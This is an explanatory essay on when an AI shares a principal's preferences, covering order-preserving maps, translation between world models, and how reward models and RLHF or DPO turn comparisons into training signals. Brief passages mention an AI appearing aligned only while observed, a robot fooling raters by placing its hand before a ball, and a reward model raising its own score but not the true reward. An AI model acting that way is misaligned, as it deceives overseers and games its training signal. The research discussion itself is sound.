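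Shared preferences aren't always necessary. If the principal can see everything the agent sees, a contract can make up for a difference in goals. A taxi driver doesn't need to care where a passenger is going, because the passenger can watch the route and refuse to pay for a detour. Shared preferences matter more when the principal can't check the AI's work, but in those cases she may also find it hard to check its preferences.

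## How the AI's options correspond to the principal's

So far the principal and the AI have ranked the same options, so the map between their rankings could send each option to itself. But a principal thinks in terms of trains and coaches, while an AI may describe the same situation in terms that match none of her concepts. We then need a map φ that pairs each of her options with one of the AI's, and the four conditions apply through that map. Weak preservation, for example, becomes

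x ≽_H y implies φ(x) ≽_A φ(y).

The answer now depends on φ as much as on the two rankings.

### Why the existence of a map is not enough

Suppose we said that an AI shares the principal's preferences if some order-preserving map exists between their rankings. Almost any AI would qualify. Take one that reverses her ranking of the journeys:

no trip ≻ change ~ coach ≻ direct.

Let φ swap "direct train" and "no trip" and map each of the other two journeys to itself. Her best option then corresponds to the AI's best, and her worst to the AI's worst. This φ is an order isomorphism, so the AI meets all four conditions even though it would rather cancel her trip than book any journey.

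The same trick works for any two strict rankings of the same finite length, because we can pair best with best, second with second, and so on. Of the 24 ways to pair four options one to one with four others, exactly one preserves order, whatever the two strict rankings are. If the rankings are complete but have ties, an order embedding exists whenever the AI's ranking has at least as many tiers as the principal's. Weak preservation is possible even with fewer tiers, since a map that sends every option to a single option is always monotone. The existence of a suitable map therefore shows, at most, that the AI's ranking has enough tiers.

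A similar problem arose in a dispute about physics, where Bertrand Russell held that we know at most the structure of the external world. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that we would then know little more than how many things there are, because any large enough collection of things has relations with the right structure. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, defends Russell and denies that the objection makes claims about structure uninformative. Even so, the principal wants to know which journey the AI will book, and she can't learn that from the number of tiers.

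Fewer AIs pass if the map must also preserve preferences between gambles. If φ pairs outcomes and leaves probabilities unchanged, the AI must match the principal's cardinal utilities through φ. Suppose her utilities for the direct train, the two middle journeys and no trip are 10, 9 and 0, and the AI's are −10, −9 and 0. Exchanging the direct train and no trip no longer works, because the middle journeys are nine tenths of the way up her scale but one tenth of the way up the AI's. An AI with utilities of 0, 9 and 10 for the same outcomes would still pass through that exchange.

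From the two rankings alone, we can't work out both how the AI's options correspond to the principal's and whether the AI shares the principal's preferences. Someone therefore has to fix the correspondence, φ, before comparing the rankings. Once φ is fixed, we can test whether the AI shares the principal's preferences. If we already knew that it did, and neither ranking had ties, we could work out φ from the rankings.

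### Shared names and first-person preferences

The simplest map sends each of the AI's options to the principal's option with the same name. This works well if every journey has a booking reference, and less well if a name can mean different things to the AI and the principal. For example, airlines can call a flight "direct" if it keeps one flight number, even if it stops on the way. A traveler who takes "direct" to mean "nonstop" could agree with the AI on every ranking and still get a flight with an unexpected stop.

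Option names that refer to the speaker, such as "I drink coffee", cause more serious trouble. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot should not want coffee for itself. The map should therefore send her "I drink coffee" to the robot's "she drinks coffee", not to the robot's "I drink coffee".

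The wrong map can even put the principal and the robot in conflict. Suppose one seat is left on a train, and each prefers "I get the seat" to "the other one gets the seat". Their first-person rankings are identical, but they rank the two actual outcomes in opposite orders.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the human and the robot the same reward function. The function scores the state of the world and both agents' actions, so it doesn't depend on who is speaking. Only the human knows the function at first, and the robot gets more reward for her by learning it.

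The office supplies example shows why the map should pair outcomes instead of actions. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, her best choice when working alone is two paperclips, worth 1.04, since any other mix is worth 1 or less. A robot that copied her would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, but it should make 50 of each, worth 50. The person and the robot can rank every pile of supplies the same way and still need to act differently, because they have different options.

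### Translating between descriptions of the world

Outcomes depend on how an agent describes the world. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

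The proposed remedy maps each state in the new description to a state in the old one, and the agent values the new state as it valued the corresponding old one. If the old description is the principal's and the new one is the AI's, the map runs from the AI's options to the principal's, because the AI needs a value for everything it can now represent.

De Blanc chooses the map by adding a second one in the opposite direction and looking for the pair that makes the two descriptions' predictions match most closely. If the agent translates a state from the new description into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new description predicts. The two descriptions should also predict the same observations.

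In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as we would hope.

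A translation may need more than a ranking of sure outcomes. The middle place, for example, corresponds to a gamble between two old places, so the agent can value it only if it knows how it ranks gambles. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place, it would now value the fourth place at 1 and the middle place at about 0.5.

The corridor's structure alone would not have determined the map, because a corridor is symmetric. A map that swapped left and right would have fit equally well, and the agent would have walked to the wrong end. That map fails only because the agent's senses and movements are the same in both descriptions. A principal and an AI usually have different senses and movements, and de Blanc leaves that case open.

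John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* discusses the case of a person and an AI. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, more than about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are. For example, someone can want a missing friend to be happy without ever finding out whether the friend is. An AI that uses the person's picture of the world may make wrong predictions, but the AI's own picture may not include the things the person cares about.

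Some of the things a principal cares about may not exist. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy. If "happy ghosts" and "unhappy ghosts" correspond to anything in the AI's description, they both correspond to a world without ghosts. When the principal strictly prefers one option to another and φ maps both to the same option, no AI can satisfy strict preservation, because it would have to rank that option above itself.

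An AI might try to avoid translation by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. *The Pointers Problem* describes how this could go wrong. She ranks a world low if one of its pictures shows news coverage of mass graves, but she doesn't notice killings that never reached the news. The AI could conclude that she prefers killings to stay hidden, because it treats her judgments of the pictures as judgments of the worlds.

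Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation between two agents' variables must exist. The agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, but each explains them with a different hidden variable. Each variable must account for everything that the two sets have in common. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's exactly when hers can be worked out from either set of observations alone. For example, any two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can work it out from either part. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other.

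Both sets of observations contain the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the two sets share, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either set of observations as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if each set determines hers on its own.

If Alice is the principal and Bob is the AI, the theorem provides a map from the AI's concepts to hers. If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its result. But it covers only concepts that leave the same information in several places, which a stranger's private happiness may not do. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the map inside a neural network.

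A wrong map between the AI's options and the principal's can make the AI infer the reverse of the principal's preference. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a walker who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she thinks of every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she considered going through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

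Rane and colleagues simulated such walkers in three mazes. When the walker ignored shortcuts, she reached her preferred goal in only one maze. A program that inferred only her preferences concluded, confidently and wrongly, that she preferred the other goal. A program that also inferred how she saw the maze identified her preference correctly. 100 human participants drew similar conclusions from the same routes. However, the simulated walkers had only two ways of seeing a maze, and real people have many more.

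The AI may also have to represent the principal's mistaken beliefs. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a response to what the viewer believed had happened, a successful grasp. They want a translation from the AI's features to the viewer's that is accurate for both what happened and what she believes happened. They prove that if such a translation exists and is linear, the AI's features can represent her values and her feedback. If only one set of values then fits the feedback, the AI can find it without knowing her concepts.

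Often more than one set fits the principal's ratings. If she never notices a security flaw in the code she rates, her ratings are compatible with her liking security flaws. In one example, adding a single program whose flaw she notices removes the ambiguity. The results are theoretical, and the suggestion to take the features from large AI models still needs testing.

### The AI's model of the principal

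In the first two statements of Worley's 2018 essay, the principal and the AI rank the same set of options. Statement 3, which assumes a conscious AI, replaces the options with thoughts. Worley then objects that two agents cannot have the same thoughts, which raises the problem of translating between them. Any two agents with different concepts face this problem, whether or not they are conscious.

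Statement 4 therefore compares the AI's preferences with its model of the principal's. If the AI believes that she ranks x at least as high as y, it must rank x at least as high as y too. Both rankings are now in the AI's own terms, so they need no translation.

An AI can satisfy this condition trivially with a crude model of the principal. If it attributes only one option to her, there are no pairs to get wrong. An AI with an elaborate but mistaken model can also pass, for example if it wrongly believes she would most like to stay at home and shares that supposed preference. Worley also worried that the principal could not check whether the condition holds, because only the AI knows its own preferences and its model of hers.

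Statement 5 keeps this condition and adds one in the other direction. If the principal believes that the AI ranks x at least as high as y, she must also rank x at least as high as y. Worley considered using the second condition alone, but an AI could then satisfy it by appearing aligned whenever she was looking. He wants the AI to learn her values, and he wants her to know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them.

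But neither condition requires the models to be accurate, so a pair of misunderstandings can satisfy both:

| Whose ranking | Ranking |
|---|---|
| The principal's | direct ≻ coach |
| The AI's | coach ≻ direct |
| The principal's, as the AI believes | coach ≻ direct |
| The AI's, as the principal believes | direct ≻ coach |

Each thinks the other agrees, and both are wrong. Requiring accurate models would exclude this case, but it would also make Statement 5 much stricter. Once their options correspond, each would have to rank x at least as high as y whenever the other did, which is an order embedding. The indifferent AI would no longer qualify unless the principal was indifferent too. But the AI also couldn't prefer one of two options she ranks equally, or rank options she hasn't compared, although Worley originally wanted to leave it free where people have no preference. He describes Statement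 3 as the special case of Statement 5 in which the two know each other's thoughts, but Statement 3 is only half of what Statement 5 requires in that case.

### An AI that misreads the menu

An AI that understands the world well can still misunderstand a request. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The AI interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

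In the model, the AI interprets a menu S as another menu, I(S), which may omit options or include some that are not on offer. It then recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest, using a strict ranking. The only restriction on I is that if S is contained in T, then I(S) must be contained in I(T). For example, an AI may misjudge what counts as economics and what counts as social science, but it must still treat economics as part of social science. I is therefore itself an order-preserving map, with menus ordered by inclusion.

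The principal sees only the AI's recommendations. Suppose the AI recommends the coach when it is the only option, and the direct train when that is added to the menu. The coach must be in the AI's reading of both menus, so the AI ranks the direct train above the coach. If the AI goes back to recommending the coach when not travelling is added as a third option, then by the same reasoning it ranks the coach above the direct train, which is a contradiction. Kops and Tsakas call the condition that rules out such cycles No Shifted Cycles. They prove that some ranking and some reading together explain the recommendations if and only if this condition holds.

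Often more than one ranking fits the AI's recommendations. Suppose the options are taking the direct train, taking the coach and making no trip, and the principal prefers them in that order. The AI recommends the direct train from every menu that includes it, and the coach from every other menu. Whenever there are at least two options, this is what she would choose. But the recommendations show only that the AI ranks the direct train above the coach. If the AI never reads making no trip as an option, it could rank it at the bottom, in the middle or at the top.

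Kops and Tsakas suggest that more training could teach an AI to interpret menus correctly. If this AI secretly ranks no trip first, correcting its reading would make it recommend no trip whenever that was on the menu. The warning sign is that the AI recommends a coach when the menu contains only no trip. A one-option menu tests whether the AI recognizes that option. If the AI recommends every option when that option is alone, its reading of each pair must include both options. Its choices from pairs then reveal its whole ranking, as long as it never picks a third option that it has read into the menu.

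The model becomes more informative if the AI's reading satisfies double monotonicity, which means that I(S) is a subset of I(T) if and only if S is a subset of T. The reading is then an order embedding of menus, so adding an option to a menu always enlarges its reading. If there are n options in all and we add them to a menu one at a time, the reading can grow at every step only by gaining exactly one option. The AI therefore reads each option as a single option and no two as the same, so it can only exchange their labels. We can learn how it has exchanged them from its choices on one-option menus, and its ranking from its choices on two-option menus.

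An AI that has the same ranking as the principal can still give bad advice if it misreads the options. In an example adapted from Kops and Tsakas to use journeys, both rank direct ≻ coach ≻ no trip, but the AI reads "direct" as the coach, "coach" as no trip and "no trip" as the direct train.

| On offer | The AI's reading | The AI recommends | The principal would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | coach | coach | direct |
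| coach | no trip | no trip | coach |
| no trip | direct | direct | no trip |
| direct, coach | coach, no trip | coach | direct |
| coach, no trip | no trip, direct | direct | coach |
| direct, no trip | coach, direct | direct | direct |
| all three | all three | direct | direct |

This AI satisfies all four conditions if φ matches options by name, but fails all four if φ sends each of the principal's options to what the AI takes it to be. She prefers the coach to no trip, but the AI takes the coach to be no trip and no trip to be the direct train, and it prefers the direct train.

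To rule out such errors, Kops and Tsakas add idempotence, which requires that reading a menu a second time changes nothing. Suppose the AI reads x as y. Reading the result again must still give y, so the AI also reads y as y. But it never reads two different options as the same, so x and y must be one option. Idempotence and double monotonicity together therefore rule out any mistake in reading menus.

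They state that an AI's recommendations fit this error-free model exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an AI that ever recommends x when y is on the menu must never recommend y when x is on the menu. The result holds only if the AI always recommends something on the menu. An AI that always recommends the direct train, even when it has sold out, satisfies the axiom as they write it. With that assumption added, an AI that satisfies the axiom reads menus correctly and has a stable ranking, but the ranking may not be the principal's. An AI that always recommends the worst journey on offer would pass, so the principal still has to compare the AI's choices from pairs of options with her own.

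## Whether the right order is enough for training

Developers also use comparisons between pairs of options to train language models. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and use its scores to improve the language model. A correct ranking of responses is enough for some uses of those scores but not others.

### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns score differences into choice probabilities, also works in reverse, so choice frequencies determine score differences:

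r(x) − r(y) = log [P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x)].

If judges choose x over y 73% of the time, x leads by 1 point; at 99.9%, it leads by 6.9 points. In practice, training adjusts the scores to minimize the sum of −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all labeled pairs. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner leads by one point, and 0.05 when it leads by three.

The size of each lead depends on an assumption about how judges err. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each judge adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a normal distribution, the same frequencies would make the 99.9% preference about 5 times as strong as the 73% preference, not 6.9 times, but the order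 of the responses would stay the same.

Developers also rarely observe how often judges prefer one response to another. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models with one another. In the data they cite, 130 language models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to score it using features it shares with other responses, and a large lead in score mostly reflects how consistently judges favored similar responses.

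### Picking the best of several responses

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can be useful even if its score differences are wrong. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Their condition, order consistency, is that for any two responses a and b, each taken together with its prompt,

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

The product of the differences in r and r̂ between two responses is positive exactly when both rewards favor the same response. If the principal has no ties, requiring this for every pair of different responses is strict preservation, which holds exactly when r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r.

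Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues aim for agreement with annotators' labels. If annotators are right more often than wrong about every pair, the ranking that agrees with them most often is the true one, because reversing any pair would lower the expected agreement. They also prove a guarantee for reward models that don't reach this maximum agreement. Suppose a reward model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15, and the annotators are reliable enough on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

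This bound is weak when labels contain errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, a reward model can agree with at most 95% of them on average, so the bound never exceeds 11%, even for a reward model that orders every pair correctly. The simpler argument about maximum agreement better supports their approach.

Order is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. The N responses are a menu, and as with the journeys, strict preservation ensures that the reward model's pick is one of the best on the menu by the true reward. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same pick as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is otherwise critical of judging reward models by their rankings, but it proves that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for this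 method.

Sun and colleagues tested their approach in more than 12,000 runs on six language models, using best-of-N selection with N = 500. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which score one response at a time by predicting whether it won its comparison. The classifiers generally selected better responses, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Another reward model supplied both the labels and the final grades, so the experiments don't show how well either method works with human judges. They also don't show whether order is enough for other kinds of training, since every run used best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

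Even in best-of-N, a ranking of the responses to one prompt doesn't show whether any of them is good, because all 500 could be wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of Bradley–Terry scores, which give developers no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Its alternative gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and anchors the scale with labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". If a developer just needs the AI to decline when it has no good answer, they could also add "I don't know" to the responses and have people rank it with the rest.

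### Training on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to change the language model itself. It increases the average score of the model's responses, minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the model's initial probabilities. If the model is flexible enough, the best probabilities come from multiplying the initial probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is the response's score, and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

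Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that are equally likely at first, and λ = 1. These three sets of scores rank them in the same order:

| Scores | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 2, 1.99, 0 | 47%, 47%, 6% |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 34%, 33%, 33% |

Lowering λ to 0.01 would give the scores 0.02, 0.01 and 0 the same effect as 2, 1 and 0. No λ would do this for 2, 1.99 and 0, because the top two scores are much closer to each other than to the lowest.

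The table shows where training ends up if it runs for long enough. Razin and colleagues study how long that takes. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores of responses sampled from the language model. It is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so it is low when the model's likely responses have similar scores.

Suppose a language model gives each of two responses half the time, and training can adjust a separate parameter for each. Slightly raising a response's parameter changes the average score at a rate equal to the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. With scores of 1 and 0, this rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the better response. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the slope that training follows is only a fiftieth as steep.

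Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds whether we measure progress by the learned reward or the true one, and however accurate the reward model is, where accuracy means the share of pairs it orders correctly.

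Their second theorem compares two reward models for the same language model. The first orders every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives a high score to one good response and orders almost all the other pairs wrongly. With 100 possible responses, it may order at most 2% of pairs correctly, yet training progresses quickly if the language model already gives the good response fairly often. The proof covers language models with a separate parameter for every response, which is a large simplification.

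Razin and colleagues then ran experiments on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model as a substitute for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made another by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows four of the rewards they used, on a common scale.

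| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They are therefore better evidence that variance matters than that accuracy does not. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner with the learned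 reward models and sometimes fell.

A correct order is not enough for efficient training. To be fast, training also needs wide score gaps between likely responses, whether or not the principal's preferences are that strong. In the first passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, because the learned model separated the likely responses more widely. Training can be slow even when the reward model has exactly the right score differences, if the principal finds the language model's usual responses almost equally good.

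The best gaps also depend on the language model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the reward model that most increased the true reward varied by language model. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every language model. It produced the largest increases in its own score, but not in the true reward.

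### Whether a win raises the winner's score

Training a reward model on a judge's preference for one response over another can lower the preferred response's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives a simple kind of example. Suppose a crude reward model gives β points per page, and a judge prefers a one-page response to a two-page response. With β = 1, their scores are 1 and 2. Training reduces the longer response's lead by lowering β, say to 0.8, and the scores become 0.8 and 1.6. The gap has narrowed from 1 to 0.8, but the preferred response's own score has also fallen.

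The same thing happens with language models. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six Llama models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to give it since the start of training, and fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. After a single training step, the preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's sometimes rose.

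Bareilles and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee holds for a large class of methods, including Bradley–Terry and DPO. If training has settled at a well-defined minimum and a developer adds one more comparison with a small weight, then under mild conditions the winner's score doesn't fall relative to the loser's. For a language model, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises or stays the same.

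That ratio can improve while the language model becomes less likely to give the response people prefer. Suppose the winner and the loser each start with a probability of 30%, and other responses share the remaining 40%. After training, the winner might have 25%, the loser 10% and the other responses 65%. The winner is now two and a half times as likely as the loser, but most of the probability is on responses that nobody compared. Bareilles and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee for a model with a separate score for every response, each of which can be adjusted freely. Such a model learns nothing about responses outside its data, so it is useless for most language tasks.

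### Trade-offs between prompts

Choosing a language model means choosing its responses to every prompt at once. Even a ranking that covers responses to different prompts may not be enough to make that choice. Suppose a user asks for the right dose of a medicine in one prompt and for help with a letter in another. Language model A gives the right dose and a clumsy letter, while language model B gives the wrong dose and an elegant letter.

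| Response | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong dose (B) | 4 | 9 |
| Elegant letter (B) | 3 | 8 |
| Clumsy letter (A) | 1 | 1 |

The learned reward puts all four responses in the right order, so it is order consistent. The true reward gives A a total of 11 and B a total of 7, but the learned reward gives A 11 and B 17. A developer who relied on the learned reward would choose B, the language model that gives the wrong dose.

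Either reward would favor a language model that could give both the right dose and the elegant letter. The right order is not enough here because the developer has to sacrifice quality on one prompt to improve it on the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) looked for such trade-offs by following 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This suggests that training makes trade-offs, although some of the increases may have come from imperfect learning rather than a limit on what the language model could do.

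Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the developer's most preferred language model. Suppose there are two prompts, and the only available language models are A, which responds better to the first prompt, and B, which responds better to the second. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one prefers A because they care more about the first prompt, and the other prefers B because they care more about the second. Both developers give identical answers to every comparison, so any such method will choose the same language model for both, and one of them will get the wrong one.

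The method lacks information about how important one prompt is relative to another. Asking about gambles between responses to the same prompt would not solve this, because the two developers in the proof agree about those gambles too.

A ranking of whole language models would supply it. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences between language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They prove that a reward function then represents those preferences, and that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all language models alike if and only if

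r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0,

where x is a prompt and y a response. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for all of them. So the missing information about strength of preference can itself come from a ranking, as long as the ranking covers language models and not just single responses. The difficulty is practical. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one person might take weeks to decide between two real language models.

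The information a reward model needs therefore depends on how the developer uses its scores:

| Use of the scores | Changes to the scores that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | Any strictly increasing function, which can vary between prompts |
| Ranking language models by average score | One positive multiplier for all prompts, and any constant for each prompt |
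| Training with a fixed penalty for changing the language model | Any constant for each prompt |

Sun and colleagues mainly study how to pick responses, and Whitfill and Slocum study how to rank language models, so most of their results are compatible. But they disagree about whether Bradley–Terry scores can measure strength of preference. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data and judges who err as the model assumes, the learned score differences approach the true ones. Whitfill and Slocum reply that fixing an obvious spelling error can win as often as correcting dangerous medical advice, just as almost everyone picks eleven dollars over ten though the gain is small.

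That is a good objection to the assumption about judges, but another of their arguments is less convincing. They point out that the strengths people report across their dataset do not follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry makes an assumption about the errors in judging any one pair, not about how strengths vary between pairs.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how much a developer could lose by using only comparisons. They model a language model as a set of strategies learned before fine-tuning, and assume that it can't always tell which strategy suits a prompt. In their simplest example, it has to use the same strategy for three prompts. Strategy A is best on two prompts and worst on the third, B is worst on those two and best on the third, and C is second on all three.

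Suppose a strategy is worth 1 on a prompt where it is best and 0 where it is worst. If second place is worth 0.9, C is best overall, with a total of 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B. If second place is worth only 0.1, C totals 0.3 and A is best. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so standard RLHF, which in effect adds up ranks, chooses A in both.

Zhao and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is possible for any language model in their framework and any training method that uses only comparisons, even with unlimited data and no errors. In the worst case, the best achievable average value exceeds the value reached by training by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suggest that this can hinder reasoning. Checking and revising one's work may seem needlessly long on most prompts and so narrowly lose many comparisons, even if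 it prevents serious mistakes on others. Their theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that typical losses are large.

### Asking people how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers. Naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took. In one example, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the labeler valued the improvement at 6.34. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

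They then changed DPO to fit the gap between two responses' scores to the amount the labeler named. Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap, even if the labeler cares very little about the difference between the responses.

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the method that used amounts favored the model labelers preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. The method that used amounts was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16, including 12 ties in which either answer counted as right. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs. But Whitfill and Slocum had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which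 may have exaggerated the difference.

They also fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on the real judgments:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
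| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods agreed with labelers about equally often. The one that used amounts did better on the pairs labelers cared about most and worse on matters of style, as we would expect if it were making better trade-offs. The Arena-Hard result is harder to interpret. Going from 3.8% to 5.9% is a large relative increase, but both versions lost most of their contests, and Whitfill and Slocum did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

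Labelers did not have to pay the amounts they named, and in a small check they agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that strength of preference is proportional to the amount named, so that an improvement worth $5 to someone matters five times as much as one worth $1. They divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation so that people who named larger sums did not count for more.

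In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) compared the order of preferences with their strength as training signals for image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several images per prompt, each scored by a reward model called PickScore, to favor the higher-scoring images. In one variant, they replaced the scores with equally spaced numbers that kept only the order. In another, they indicated only which image was best. The table shows the average results on one set of test prompts, measured by PickScore and by ImageReward, a reward model not used in training.

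| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| Order only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Best image only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Full scores | 21.992 | 0.811 |

Training on full scores did best, but training on only the identity of the best image gave more than 90% of the improvement on both measures. Training on the full order gave about 64%, even though the order contains more information. This is likely in part because this kind of training method can't use an order without assigning numbers to it. Equally spaced numbers treat the gap between the two worst images as just as important as the gap between the two best, while marking only the winner concentrates training on the best image. How a developer turns a ranking into numbers can therefore matter more than how much of the ranking the data contain. The experiment tests whether training can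 use the gaps between scores, but because a reward model supplied the scores, it doesn't test whether people could report those gaps accurately.

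## Several principals at once

The people whose comparisons train a reward model often disagree, and a single AI may have to act for all of them. Suppose two friends ask an AI to book one journey for both, and one prefers the train while the other prefers the coach. An AI with a complete ranking can't share both preferences. If it ranks either journey higher, it reverses one friend's preference, and if it ranks them equally, it shares neither. Weakly preserving both rankings requires a tie, so an AI that had to do this for a large and varied group would be indifferent among almost all its options.

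### Preferences that everyone shares

A more modest aim is to preserve only the preferences that everyone shares. The group then counts as preferring x to y when every member strictly prefers x to y. This relation is transitive if each member's ranking is, and it leaves a pair of options unranked when members disagree about them. Economists call the requirement to share these unanimous preferences the weak Pareto condition. It requires strictly preserving the group's partial order, which an AI with a complete ranking can always do by keeping that order and ranking the remaining pairs consistently with it. An AI that copies one member's ranking and ignores everyone else also satisfies the condition.

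The condition may settle very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives a pattern of three rankings that we can apply to three friends and three journeys:

- First friend: train ≻ coach ≻ flight
- Second friend: coach ≻ flight ≻ train
- Third friend: flight ≻ train ≻ coach

The friends disagree about every pair of journeys, so all 13 complete rankings of the three satisfy the Pareto condition, including the one that ranks them all equally. If there is also a fourth option, no trip, which everyone likes least, the condition puts it last and leaves 13 of the 75 complete rankings of four options.

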